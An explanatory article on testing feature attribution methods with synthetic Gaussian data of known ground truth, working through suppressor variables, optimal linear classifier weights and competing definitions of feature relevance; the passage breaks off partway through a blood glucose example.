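# Testing Feature Attribution Methods on Synthetic Gaussian Data with Known Ground Truth

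## Why test attribution methods on generated data?

A feature attribution method scores each input, or feature, of a machine learning model by how much it matters. For example, if a neural network uses age, blood pressure and a list of existing conditions to predict whether a patient in intensive care will survive, the method gives one score for age, one for blood pressure, and so on. For images, the features are pixels, and the scores are usually shown as a heat map over the picture. Feature attribution is the main approach in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI), the field that tries to make the behaviour of models understandable to people.

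Many attribution methods exist, and they often disagree. To find out which are right, researchers need cases where they already know the answer, called the ground truth. One way to get such cases is to generate the data. They pick a probability distribution, often a Gaussian (the bell curve, extended to several features at once), and decide which features will carry information about the target, the quantity the model has to predict. Then they draw samples and compare a method's scores with the ground truth.

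### What people use the scores for

*Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2026) lists three purposes for explaining models: checking models and their data, making scientific discoveries, and finding something to change.

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) gives the best-known example of using attribution scores to check a model. Its classifier sorted newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism and classified 94% of unseen posts correctly. Despite this accuracy, the attribution scores showed that it relied on "Posting", "Host" and "Re", words unrelated to either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

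In scientific discovery, researchers use attribution scores to draw conclusions about the world. A geneticist might train a model to predict a disease, then study the highest-scoring genes in the laboratory. Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2023) write in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* that when a method highlights a brain region in a model of a neurological disease, the region is typically interpreted as a correlate or even a cause of the disease. They consider that inference invalid.

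People also use explanations to choose interventions. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) gives the example of a bank that refuses a loan to someone earning £30,000 and tells the applicant that £45,000 would have been enough. This explanation helps the applicant, who wants a different output from the bank's model. But a doctor who uses attributions to choose a medication wants a different outcome for the patient, and a change that moves the model's prediction may not help the patient.

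So the newsgroup check needs the truth about a model, while the geneticist needs the truth about a disease, and both read it off the same kind of number. (Which features ought to count as relevant is a question with several defensible answers, and a later section takes it up.)

### What the methods compute

The oldest attribution score is a model's own weights. A linear model multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) treated it as obvious that the size of these weights defines the importance of the pixels. They extended this idea to deep networks using the gradient, the rate at which the output changes as each pixel changes, which in a linear model is the same as the weights. Much of the research on generated data tests whether the size of a weight does define a feature's importance.

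A more obvious defect of gradients is that they are zero wherever a function is flat, even if the feature matters. For example, a function of one feature might rise linearly from 0 to 1 as the feature goes from 0 to 1, then stay at 1. When the feature is 2, the gradient is 0, although the feature is the only reason the output is not 0. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) proposed integrated gradients, which deals with this by averaging the gradient along the straight line from a neutral baseline input (such as a black image) to the actual input, then multiplying by the distance travelled. In the example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 on half of the path and 0 on the other half, so it averages 1/2. Multiplying by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1, which is the whole change in the output.

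*On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) introduced layer-wise relevance propagation. The method divides a network's output among the neurons that fed into it, then repeats this layer by layer back to the pixels, keeping the total constant.

Other methods need only the model's inputs and outputs. LIME, the method behind the newsgroup example, makes many altered copies of one input, records the model's output on each, and fits a simple linear model that gives the closest copies the most weight. The linear model's coefficients are the scores. Permutation importance shuffles one feature's values across the whole dataset and measures how much the error grows. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (Fisher, Rudin and Dominici, 2018) expresses this as a ratio, where 2 means the error doubles and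 1 means it doesn't change. A counterfactual explanation is the smallest change to an input that would alter the decision, as in the loan example.

Shapley values come from cooperative game theory. A feature's Shapley value is the change in the prediction when that feature is added, averaged over all possible orders of adding the features. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built the popular SHAP software on this idea. The calculation needs a rule for what the model outputs when some features are missing, and different rules give different Shapley values.

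These procedures can disagree even on very small problems. Sundararajan and colleagues consider a function that returns the smaller of two numbers, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). Integrated gradients gives all the credit to the first number, because it is the smaller one at every point on the path. The Shapley calculation gives each number half, because whichever number is changed from its baseline last raises the output from 0 to 1, and each is last in one of the two possible orders. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring either answer "seems somewhat subjective". Even without a hidden network or noisy data, knowing the function is not enough to determine which answer is right.

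Attribution scores can be global, describing the whole model, or local, describing one prediction. Permutation importance is global; LIME, integrated gradients and counterfactuals are local. Suppose a linear model gives age a weight of 0.5, which is a global score, and the average age is 50. Lundberg and Lee show that if the features are independent, a feature's Shapley value in a linear model is its weight times its value minus its average, with the subtraction done first. Age therefore gets a local score of 10 for a 70-year-old and 0 for a 50-year-old, even though the model uses age in both predictions.

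### Why real data do not settle the matter

If a heat map of a chest scan highlights a patch outside the lungs, the method may be wrong, or it may be right and the model may be relying on a mark left by the scanner. Sundararajan and colleagues could not think of an empirical test that could distinguish between a faulty method, a faulty model and artefacts caused by altering the data. They used axioms instead, such as the requirement that a feature must score zero if the function does not depend on it. Haufe and colleagues accept such axioms as sanity checks but point out that they do not specify what a correct explanation would be.

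Fisher and colleagues stress that many models can predict almost equally well while relying on entirely different features, so even a doctor who knows everything about a disease does not know which of its signs a particular network uses. For this reason, *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) calls the ground truth for explanations on real datasets "fundamentally ill-defined". Accurate predictions also reveal little about which features a network uses. In *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks*, Re Depaolini and Hasson (2026) trained small add-ons to existing vision networks to predict how authentic people would find an image. The predictions were good, but three attribution techniques failed to identify the cues behind the human ratings, and one family of networks mainly tracked image quality.

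Researchers have relied on two substitutes for a known answer. One is to ask people whether the explanation looks right. An expert may reject a correct explanation because the model has found a previously unknown pattern. Experts may also accept a wrong one. Haufe and colleagues note that heat maps often resemble the output of a simple edge detector, and an outline of the object looks convincing whatever the model has learned. Drawing boxes around the objects beforehand and counting how much of the score falls inside does not solve this problem, because the leaf under a butterfly can be a good reason for a network to answer "butterfly". Haufe and colleagues also cite experiments in which people followed an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) collects similar findings about the explanations that language models write for their own answers,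 which people often find persuasive even when the answer is wrong.

The other substitute, which doesn't involve people, is to delete the features with the highest scores and check whether the model's performance drops. If it does, the method passes as "faithful". Variants of this test remain standard, among them the insertion and deletion curves in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026). The deleted features have to be replaced with something, and the replacement can itself affect performance. A network that has never seen a photograph with a grey square in it may do worse because of the square, and then the drop is not evidence that the missing pixels mattered. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) describes an experiment in which the ranking of six attribution methods changed with the choice of replacement. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) tried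 to solve this by retraining the network on the altered images, so that they would no longer be unfamiliar. But the retrained network is not the one whose behaviour needed explaining, and its accuracy may hold up because another feature carries the same information. Even without artefacts, removing a feature that carries no information about the target can reduce performance, as an exact calculation will show.

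Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, mention a review that counted more than 400 metrics for judging explanations, with no consensus among them. They argue that these metrics are unreliable largely because there is no external reference.

Generated data supply that reference only in part, because whoever generates the data knows which features carry information about the target but not necessarily which ones a trained model uses. The software package *xaitimesynth* (2026) plants distinguishing patterns in artificial time series, on the assumption that an accurate model "likely" relies on the pattern if nothing else separates the classes. *XAI-Units* (2025) argues that ground truth derived from synthetic data is trustworthy only when the evaluator pairs the data with a handcrafted model. Gaussian data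 make that pairing easy because the best possible classifier for them can be written as a formula.

### Means, covariances and the Gaussian

Suppose four healthy people aged 30, 40, 60 and 70 have blood pressures of 110, 125, 125 and 140, respectively. The mean is the ordinary average, here 50 for age and 125 for pressure. The variance is the average squared difference from the mean, here 250 for age and 112.5 for pressure. The covariance measures whether two features move together. Multiplying each person's differences from the two means and averaging the products gives a covariance of 150, which is positive because the older people tend to have higher pressures. The correlation is the covariance divided by the product of the square roots of the two variances. It always lies between −1 and 1, and here it is 0.89.

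A multivariate Gaussian is a bell curve over several features at once. A list of means and a table of variances and covariances, the covariance matrix, fix it completely. Fix the age as well, and the blood pressure still follows a bell curve, with a new mean and a new variance:

mean pressure at a given age = 125 + (150 / 250) × (age − 50)

variance at a given age = 112.5 − 150² / 250 = 22.5

If the four people represent a Gaussian population, the expected pressure is 137 for a healthy 70-year-old and 113 for a healthy 30-year-old. Knowing the age reduces the variance to a fifth.

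A feature is independent of the target if learning the feature's value leaves the target's probabilities unchanged. It is conditionally independent of the target, given another feature, if learning its value changes nothing further once the other feature is known. *Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026) uses these as separate definitions of an irrelevant feature, and neither implies the other. For example, if a disease raises blood pressure by 15 points, the pressure rounded to the nearest ten is associated with the disease but adds no information once the exact reading is known, so it is irrelevant only under the second definition.

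Haufe and colleagues illustrate the less intuitive, opposite case with an example in which a disease is related to blood pressure but not to age, while normal blood pressure depends on age. With the numbers above, 137 is the expected reading for a healthy 70-year-old. In a 30-year-old, the same reading is 24 points too high for a healthy person but only 9 too high for a sick one, so it suggests the disease. Age therefore carries a good deal of information about who is ill once blood pressure is known, even though it carries none on its own.

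### Why Gaussian data in particular

One reason to use Gaussian data is that averages such as the pressure at a given age are easy to calculate. Some versions of the Shapley value need a model's average output when only some features are known. This is hard to estimate from hospital records, where there may be no two patients who match on age, weight and medication, but for a Gaussian it can be calculated in one line. Independence is also easy to arrange, because two jointly Gaussian features are independent if their covariance is zero. This isn't true of distributions in general. For example, a number drawn symmetrically around zero has zero covariance with its own square, even though it determines the square.

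The best classifier is exact too. Suppose one feature has mean +1 in one class and −1 in the other, with the same variance *s*² in both, and the classes are equally common. The sensible rule is to choose the class under which the observed value *x* is more probable. The logarithm of the ratio of the two bell curves is

[(*x* + 1)² − (*x* − 1)²] / 2*s*² = 2*x* / *s*²

The squared terms cancel, leaving a linear function of *x*. This happens with any number of features, provided both classes have the same covariance matrix. Wilming and colleagues can therefore use a linear classifier on their generated images, knowing that no other kind of rule would do better. We can calculate these weights without training, so we know exactly what rule the model uses.

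With a linear model and Gaussian features, many importance scores can also be written as formulas. The variance of *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ is *w*₁² times the first variance, plus *w*₂² times the second, plus 2*w*₁*w*₂ times the covariance. Shuffling one feature, as permutation importance requires, keeps both variances the same but removes the covariance and any link between that feature and the target. The increase in squared error can then be found by subtraction. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) analyzes a range of popular methods this way, using two features and leaving the variances and correlation as symbols. If such a formula gives credit to a feature that is independent of the target, the cause can't be a small sample or a badly trained network.

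## How are the data built, and why does the best classifier use an uninformative feature?

The simplest useful test case has two features and two classes, and the classes differ in only one of the features. Wilming and colleagues used it for their exact calculations. Clark, Karastoyanov and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of whitening on explanation performance*, took it up again to see whether removing correlations from the data beforehand improves the explanations. One equation generates all the data:

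*x* = *a* · *y* + noise

Here *x* is the list of feature values and *y* is the target, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The signal pattern *a* has one number per feature, which sets how strongly the class shifts that feature. The noise is Gaussian with mean zero and covariance matrix Σ, and is independent of the class. The features therefore average *a* in class +1 and −*a* in class −1, and vary around those averages in the same way.

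In the running example, *a* = (1, 0), so the class moves feature 1 up or down by 1 and does not affect feature 2. The noise has a variance of 0.8 in feature 1 and 0.5 in feature 2, with a correlation of 0.8. Its covariance is the correlation times the two standard deviations, or 0.8 × 0.894 × 0.707 = 0.506.

To draw one example, a computer flips a coin for *y* and takes two independent numbers, *u* and *v*, from a standard bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. Then

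feature 1 = *y* + 0.716*u* + 0.537*v*

feature 2 = 0.707*u*

The variances are 0.716² + 0.537² ≈ 0.8 and 0.707² ≈ 0.5, as intended. Feature 2 contains no *y*, so its distribution is the same in both classes, and a classifier that sees only feature 2 can do no better than a coin flip. But feature 2 shares *u* with feature 1.

### The best possible rule

For a single feature, the best rule came from comparing the heights of two bell curves. With several features, it amounts to choosing the class whose mean is nearer to *x*, as long as the distance takes the noise into account. A displacement that the noise often produces should count for little, and one that it rarely produces should count for a lot. Wilming and colleagues use the squared Mahalanobis distance, which does this:

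(*x* − mean)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*x* − mean)

Σ⁻¹ is the inverse of the noise covariance, the matrix that undoes multiplication by Σ. The ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row, so that the product is a single number. With one feature, the formula is just the squared difference divided by the variance. Subtracting the distance to *a* from the distance to −*a* gives

(*x* + *a*)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*x* + *a*) − (*x* − *a*)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*x* − *a*) = 4 *a*ᵀ Σ⁻¹ *x*

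If the result is positive, *x* is nearer to *a*, and the rule assigns it to class +1. As with a single feature, the squared terms cancel and leave a weighted sum, with weights *w* proportional to Σ⁻¹*a*. The sum needs no added constant because the classes are equally common and their means are mirror images. This rule is the Bayes-optimal classifier. The same derivation applies to a later benchmark with 64 pixels.

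Multiplying all the weights by the same positive number changes no decision, so Wilming and colleagues scale them to a length of 1, meaning that their squares add up to 1. If *s*₁ and *s*₂ are the standard deviations of the noise, *c* is its correlation and *a* is (1, 0), the formula reduces to

*w*₂ / *w*₁ = −*c* *s*₁ / *s*₂

In the running example, the ratio is −1.012, and the unit-length weights are 0.703 for feature 1 and −0.711 for feature 2. Feature 2 has the larger weight in absolute value, even though it carries no information about the class.

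### How the noise cancels

The ratio of 1.012 is exactly what it takes to get rid of *u*. Multiplying feature 2 by 1.012 gives 0.716*u*, which is the amount of *u* in feature 1, so

feature 1 − 1.012 × feature 2 = *y* + 0.537*v*

Suppose the true class is +1 and the computer draws *u* = −1.5 and *v* = −0.3. Feature 1 is then −0.23 and feature 2 is −1.06. Someone who sees only feature 1 would put the probability of class +1 at 36% and pick the wrong class. But feature 2 is unusually low, which suggests that the shared noise has lowered feature 1 too. Correcting for this adds 1.07 to feature 1, which raises it to 0.84 and the probability of class +1 to 99.7%.

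The classifier makes an error when the noise exceeds 1 in the wrong direction, so its accuracy depends on the size of the noise. In feature 1 the noise has a standard deviation of 0.894, and an error requires a deviation of at least 1.118 standard deviations in that direction. Gaussian noise deviates that far 13.2% of the time, which gives feature 1 alone an accuracy of 86.8%. The subtraction reduces the standard deviation to 0.537, so an error requires 1.863 standard deviations and the accuracy rises to 96.9%. Feature 2 alone gives an accuracy of 50%, but adding it to feature 1 removes about three quarters of the errors.

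The corrected value contains no *u*, and feature 2 consists only of *u*. The classifier's output is therefore statistically independent of feature 2, which is odd because feature 2 has the larger weight. Haufe and colleagues observe the same thing in a simpler case, where feature 1 equals the target minus feature 2. Adding the two features with equal weights recovers the target exactly, yet the output is again independent of feature 2. They think such cases call into question what it means for a model to "use" a feature.

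### Suppressor variables

Feature 2 is a suppressor variable, a feature that is independent of the target but improves the prediction by cancelling noise in another feature. Age was the suppressor variable in the blood-pressure example.

Wilming and colleagues describe a similar case with sex. A disease is equally common in men and women and changes the level of some marker in the blood, but the two sexes have different healthy levels. Suppose healthy women average 40, healthy men average 50, and the disease adds 10. A reading of 50 could then belong to an ill woman or a healthy man. A model can tell them apart by subtracting 10 from every man's reading, which requires a negative weight on being male. A clinician who looked at the weights might wrongly conclude that men are less likely to have the disease. Audits for discrimination face the same difficulty. Haufe and colleagues point out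 that a high score for a protected attribute such as sex may only mean that the model is removing the attribute's influence from another feature.

The idea comes from psychological testing. According to *Suppression situations in psychological research* (1991), the psychologist Paul Horst noticed in 1941 that a variable with no correlation to an outcome could still improve predictions of that outcome because it correlated with the other predictors. He called these variables suppressors because they suppress irrelevant variation in those predictors. For example, suppose an employer tests mechanical skill with a written exam. The scores will partly reflect how well the applicants read, even if reading is irrelevant to the job. A reading test would not predict who makes a good mechanic, but subtracting some of the reading score from the exam score would leave a better measure of mechanical skill.

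Psychologists use regression and measure its success by *R*², the share of the outcome's variance that the predictors account for. *Simpson's Paradox, Lord's Paradox, and Suppression Effects are the same phenomenon* gives the classical definition of a suppressor as a predictor that has zero correlation with the outcome but raises *R*² when added to the model. In the running example, feature 1 alone accounts for 56% of the variance of *y*, feature 2 alone accounts for none of it, and the two together account for 78%.

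In 1974 A. J. Conger broadened the term by defining a suppressor by its effect on the other predictors, so that a variable could qualify even if it was correlated with the outcome. *Role of Suppressor Variables in Primary Prevention Obesity Research* lists two such cases besides the classical one. In negative suppression, a variable's weight has the opposite sign to its correlation with the outcome. In reciprocal suppression, two predictors both correlate positively with the outcome but negatively with each other. Research on attribution methods mostly sticks to the classical kind, because only classical suppressors carry no information about the target on their own. It is less clear how often suppressors occur in practice, though Pandey and Elliott (2010), in *Suppressor Variables in Social Work Research*, suspect that they are more common in their field than researchers realize.

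Neuroscientists encountered the problem when they began using classifiers on brain recordings. In *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (2013), Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues imagine two recording channels. The first picks up the brain signal of interest and a strong heartbeat, and the second picks up only the heartbeat. Subtracting the second from the first recovers the signal, with weights of 1 and −1. Someone who read the weights as a map of the brain signal would place it equally in both channels. According to the paper, the two non-zero weights show only that at least one of the channels contains the signal. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) still uses the same subtraction to introduce the problem.

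The paper's second example is Gaussian. The class means are +1.5 and −1.5 in channel 1 and zero in channel 2, the noise variances are 1.02 and 0.15, and the noise covariance is −0.30. The best classifier gives channel 2 twice the weight of channel 1. In a sample from this distribution, the correlation with the class was 0.83 for channel 1, 0.04 for channel 2 and 0.92 for the weighted sum. Channel 2's true correlation is zero, so the 0.04 is due to chance. Haufe and colleagues chose these numbers to get the factor of two, so the example shows that the best classifier can give an uninformative channel more weight, but not that this is typical.

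The features can also be time intervals rather than places in the brain. To detect the response to a stimulus, a classifier might compare brain activity just after the stimulus with activity just before it. The earlier interval can then get a large weight, even though the stimulus hadn't occurred yet.

This happens even when the model is fitted well. In Haufe and colleagues' account, the weights both amplify the signal and suppress the noise, and you generally can't tell from a single weight which it is doing. That doesn't matter for a device that lets a paralysed patient communicate, which only has to read the brain state accurately, but a surgeon who used the weights to decide where to cut could remove the wrong tissue and miss the right tissue. Haufe and colleagues' remedy for linear models, the activation pattern, replaces each weight with the covariance between the feature and the model's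 output.

### What each setting controls

The mean separation, the size of *a*, determines how easy the task is. Doubling *a* to (2, 0) raises the accuracy of feature 1 alone from 86.8% to 98.7%. But the unit-length weights stay the same, because Σ⁻¹*a* also doubles and keeps its direction. Feature 2 therefore keeps the larger weight even when feature 1 alone is nearly enough to classify the data.

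More noise in feature 1 makes the task harder and increases the relative weight of the suppressor, since there is more noise to cancel. The noise variance of feature 2 doesn't affect accuracy. If feature 2 is half as spread out, doubling its relative weight cancels the same noise equally well. This makes it easy to build cases where the suppressor has the larger weight. With noise variances of 1 and 0.15 and a correlation of −0.8, Wilming and colleagues get a suppressor with more than twice the weight of the informative feature. They use this case to argue that keeping only the highest-ranked features would not solve the problem.

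The correlation determines how much noise the classifier can remove. A share *c*² of the noise variance in feature 1 disappears, and a share 1 − *c*² remains. With the variances of the running example, this gives:

| Noise correlation | Weight of feature 1 | Weight of feature 2 | Accuracy with both features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 86.8% |
| 0.4 | 0.892 | −0.451 | 88.9% |
| 0.8 | 0.703 | −0.711 | 96.9% |
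| 0.95 | 0.640 | −0.769 | 99.98% |
| −0.8 | 0.703 | 0.711 | 96.9% |

When the correlation is zero, feature 2 can't help the classifier, and its weight is zero. A researcher can therefore test a method with and without the suppressor by changing the correlation, while feature 2 stays independent of the class. A negative correlation makes the weight positive, so the sign of the weight reflects the noise, not a tendency for one class to have higher values of feature 2.

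The size of the weight is also a poor guide to how much the feature helps. At a correlation of 0.4, feature 2 already has half the weight of feature 1, but it adds only about two percentage points of accuracy.

### The ranking depends on the units

Comparing the sizes of weights is also risky because a weight's size depends on its feature's units. Recording feature 2 in units a tenth as large makes its values ten times larger and its best weight ten times smaller, without changing the predictions.

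The usual remedy is to standardise the features, dividing each by its standard deviation over the whole dataset. For feature 1, that standard deviation reflects both the noise and the difference between the classes. Clark and colleagues give its total variance as *s*₁² + 1, which is 1.8 here, while the variance of feature 2 remains 0.5. Standardising therefore multiplies the first weight by 1.342 and the second by 0.707. After scaling back to unit length, the weights are 0.882 and −0.471, so the order of their magnitudes has reversed. The order also reverses in the neuroimaging example, where the weight of channel 2 goes from twice that of channel 1 to less than half of it.

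The claim that an uninformative feature can have the largest weight is weaker than it sounds for two features, because a suppressor in this model never has the largest weight after standardising. With three features, it can. Suppose features 1 and 2 each consist of *y*, shared noise with a variance of 1, and their own noise with a variance of 0.25, while feature 3 is the shared noise alone. The best weights are in the proportion 1, 1 and −2, because feature 3 has to cancel the shared noise in both of the others. Standardising changes them to 1.5, 1.5 and −2, so the suppressor still has the largest weight in absolute value.

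What survives any choice of units is that the suppressor's weight is not zero. Rescaling a feature multiplies its weight by a positive number, which can't turn a non-zero weight into zero. The formula for standardised regression weights in *Simpson's Paradox is suppression, but Lord's Paradox is neither* leads to the same conclusion. For the second of two predictors, the weight is

(*r*ᵧ₂ − *r*ᵧ₁ *r*₁₂) / (1 − *r*₁₂²)

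where *r*ᵧ₁ and *r*ᵧ₂ are the correlations of the two predictors with the outcome, and *r*₁₂ is their correlation with each other. A suppressor has *r*ᵧ₂ = 0. That removes the first term, but the second remains as long as the predictors are correlated and the first one is informative. The formula applies to the classifier as well, because a least-squares regression on the class labels gives the same weights up to a common factor.

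### The same weights from different data

Haufe and colleagues argue in their recent paper that nobody can interpret a model's weights without knowing how its training data were distributed, because the same weights can cancel noise in one dataset and combine separate pieces of evidence in another. A small change to the running example shows this. The two noise variances stay the same, but the correlation is now zero and the class also shifts feature 2, by −0.632 in class +1 and +0.632 in class −1. The best classifier has the same weights as before, 0.703 and −0.711, but feature 2 now carries information about the class and could be used alone to classify 81.4% of the examples correctly.

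An informative feature can also be useless to the best classifier. This happens when the correlation is back at 0.8 and the shift is reversed, so that feature 2 is higher in class +1. Feature 2 alone still gives an accuracy of 81.4%, but its best weight is now zero because feature 1 already contains all of its information about the class.

| Signal pattern | Noise correlation | Best weights | Accuracy, feature 2 alone | Accuracy, both features |
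|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.8 | 0.703, −0.711 | 50% | 96.9% |
| (1, −0.632) | 0 | 0.703, −0.711 | 81.4% | 92.4% |
| (1, 0.632) | 0.8 | 1, 0 | 81.4% | 86.8% |

A method that uses only the model must give the same result for the first two datasets, even if that isn't the result the user wanted.

Real features will rarely fall neatly into one of these rows. Wilming and colleagues do not expect real suppressors to be perfectly uncorrelated with the target, and they also consider a version in which feature 2 contains a small share of the signal. They concede that the true importance of feature 2 is then unclear, except that it should not be zero.

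## Which features should count as relevant?

Feature 2 in the running example is independent of the class, yet the best classifier gives it the larger weight. Whether it is relevant depends on the definition of relevance, and there are several sensible ones. Because we know the distribution, we can calculate the ground truth under each definition. A method can therefore be correct under some definitions but not others.

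### Four definitions

Yasenov and Adams-Cohen (2026), in *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models*, set out four definitions of importance, which they needed as an answer key for simulations with trained models. All four describe the distribution that the data come from, so their values don't depend on any particular model or sample. The starting point is the predictive value of a set of features *S*:

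*v*(*S*) = error of the best constant guess − error of the best prediction from *S*

The error here is the average squared error. Since the target in the running example has a variance of 1, *v*(*S*) is simply *R*², the share of the variance that the features explain. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen let the best prediction take any form, but the best linear prediction is easier to work out by hand:

- With no features, the value is 0.
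- Feature 1 has a variance of 1.8, and the class accounts for 1 of that. Its value alone is 1 / 1.8 = 0.556.
- Feature 2 contains nothing of the class, so its value alone is 0.
- With both features, the prediction can cancel the shared noise. What remains is *y* plus noise with a variance of 0.288, so the value is 1 / 1.288 = 0.776.

A non-linear prediction would explain somewhat more, because the target only takes the values +1 and −1. But any feature with zero importance in this section would still have zero importance.

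The definitions differ in which of these values they compare:

- Use by the optimal model is a yes-or-no matter. A feature counts if no function of the other features can match the best prediction. For a linear rule, this normally means that the feature's weight is not zero. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen call it structural importance.
- Standalone importance is *v*({*j*}), the value of feature *j* when used alone. Papers often call it marginal importance.
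- Conditional importance is *v*(all features) − *v*(all features except *j*), the loss from leaving out feature *j* and making the best of the rest.
- The Shapley share is the average of *v*(*S* with *j*) − *v*(*S*) over all orders of adding the features, where *S* is the set of features added before *j*.

The Shapley share uses the same averaging as the Shapley values that explain single predictions, but it divides up explained variance instead of one output.

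Feature 2's conditional importance is 0.7764 − 0.5556 = 0.221. Two features can be added in two orders. Feature 2 adds nothing if it comes first and 0.221 if it comes second, so its Shapley share is the average, 0.110.

| Definition | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used by the optimal model | yes | yes | – |
| Standalone importance | 0.556 | 0 | 0.556 |
| Conditional importance | 0.776 | 0.221 | 0.997 |
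| Shapley share | 0.666 | 0.110 | 0.776 |

Only the Shapley shares add up to what the two features explain together. The sum of the standalone values leaves out the benefit of cancelling the noise, and the sum of the conditional values includes it twice, because removing either feature prevents the cancellation.

None of these numbers is the size of a weight, but conditional importance is closely related to it. For a linear prediction, it equals the squared regression weight multiplied by the variance the feature has left once the other features are known. The regression weights here are nearly equal in size, at 0.776 and −0.786. But feature 1 has a variance of 1.288 left once feature 2 is known, while feature 2 has only 0.358 left once feature 1 is known. Their conditional importances are therefore 0.776 and 0.221. Unlike the weights, these values stay the same when a feature's units change.

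### A useful feature with a weight of zero

The opposite of a suppressor is a feature that predicts the class but has no weight. Feature 2 is an example in the earlier dataset with *a* = (1, 0.632) and a noise correlation of 0.8. Its *R*² alone is 0.4 / 0.9 = 0.444, not far below the 0.556 of feature 1, but its best weight is exactly zero.

The reason is that with these numbers

feature 2 = 0.632 × feature 1 + extra noise

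where the extra noise has a variance of 0.18 and is independent of both feature 1 and the class. Feature 2 is a shrunken, noisier copy of feature 1, so anyone who already has feature 1 learns nothing more about the class from it. Such a feature is a proxy. The number 0.632 is the noise covariance divided by the noise variance of feature 1, 0.506 / 0.8, and any other shift would give feature 2 a non-zero weight.

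Unlike in these two datasets, the noise in a third dataset, described earlier, is uncorrelated and the class shifts feature 2 the other way, so the two features are separate pieces of evidence.

| Role of feature 2 | Best weight | Standalone | Conditional | Shapley share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suppressor: *a* = (1, 0), correlation 0.8 | −0.711 | 0 | 0.221 | 0.110 |
| Proxy: *a* = (1, 0.632), correlation 0.8 | 0 | 0.444 | 0 | 0.222 |
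| Separate evidence: *a* = (1, −0.632), correlation 0 | −0.711 | 0.444 | 0.117 | 0.281 |

A feature's weight can be misleading because it may be large when the feature has no association with the target, or zero when the association is strong. Conditional importance doesn't solve this problem. It is zero for the proxy, and it is higher for the suppressor than for the feature that carries separate evidence, although the weights are the same. The Shapley share doesn't identify a feature's role either. A proxy that explained 22.1% of the variance alone and nothing beyond feature 1 would get the same share as the suppressor, 0.110.

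Features that partly duplicate each other cause a milder version of the same problem. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen include pairs of features that affect the target only through their average. In the linear case, if the correlation within a pair is 0.9, either feature alone provides 95% of what the pair provides. Each therefore has high standalone importance, but dropping one loses only the remaining 5%. Raskutti and colleagues give the example of a model that averages two identical features, where either one could be deleted without making the predictions worse. A researcher who dropped every feature with zero conditional importance would drop both copies and lose the signal they carry.

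Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, show how this can affect scientific discovery. They used gene activity measurements from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response as the sum of 40 genes, chosen at random from 1,000, plus noise. They fitted a Lasso regression, which sets many weights to zero and tends to keep only some of the genes in a correlated group. One version of the Shapley value gives no credit to genes the model leaves out. Another also credits genes that correlate with the ones in the model, and its ranking recovered more of the 40 true genes. Chen and colleagues got a similar improvement when they instead replaced the Lasso with a regression that spreads its weights over correlated genes. Every gene worth finding contributed to the response, so the simulation shows the danger of missing informative features but doesn't test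 whether a method credits features that only cancel noise.

According to *A Rigorous Information-Theoretic Definition of Redundancy and Relevancy in Feature Selection* (2021), John and colleagues introduced the terms "strong" and "weak" relevance in 1994 because dividing features into only relevant and irrelevant gave odd results when features were redundant. A strongly relevant feature provides information about the target that the other features cannot replace, while a weakly relevant one provides information that they already contain. By this standard, the suppressor is strongly relevant and the proxy only weakly relevant, which reverses their ranking by standalone importance.

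### The case for requiring an association

Wilming and colleagues argue that a feature should have a statistical association with the target before anyone calls it important. They define the set of features that a method may highlight using the data alone:

permitted features = all features that are not independent of *y*

This set contains only feature 1 in the running example and both features in the mirror case. It is an upper limit because a particular model may ignore some of the associated features, and a method that leaves those out is not wrong.

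Haufe and colleagues express the same idea as a requirement on attribution methods, the statistical association property:

non-zero importance for feature *j* ⇒ feature *j* is associated with the target

The implication only goes one way, so a method that gave every feature a score of zero would satisfy it. Haufe and colleagues describe this condition as necessary but not sufficient.

Their argument starts from how people use the scores. A geneticist who follows up the highest-scoring genes assumes that those genes are related to the disease. A doctor looking for something to treat makes the same assumption, and so does a radiologist who distrusts a model because its heat map highlights healthy tissue. Haufe and colleagues think that anyone who uses attributions in these ways is in effect asserting that the property holds. If it doesn't, the geneticist may spend months on a gene that is unrelated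 to the disease. The radiologist may also be wrong to distrust the model. Wilming and colleagues point out that a doctor who sees a high score on a variable known to be unrelated to a disease may reject a model that is working well.

Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, give an example where the wrong conclusion is easy to spot. A patient takes a blood glucose test for diabetes but has eaten breakfast, against the doctor's instructions. The reading follows the formula

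glucose = 85 + 0.4 × carbohydrates eaten + 40 (if diabetic) + noise

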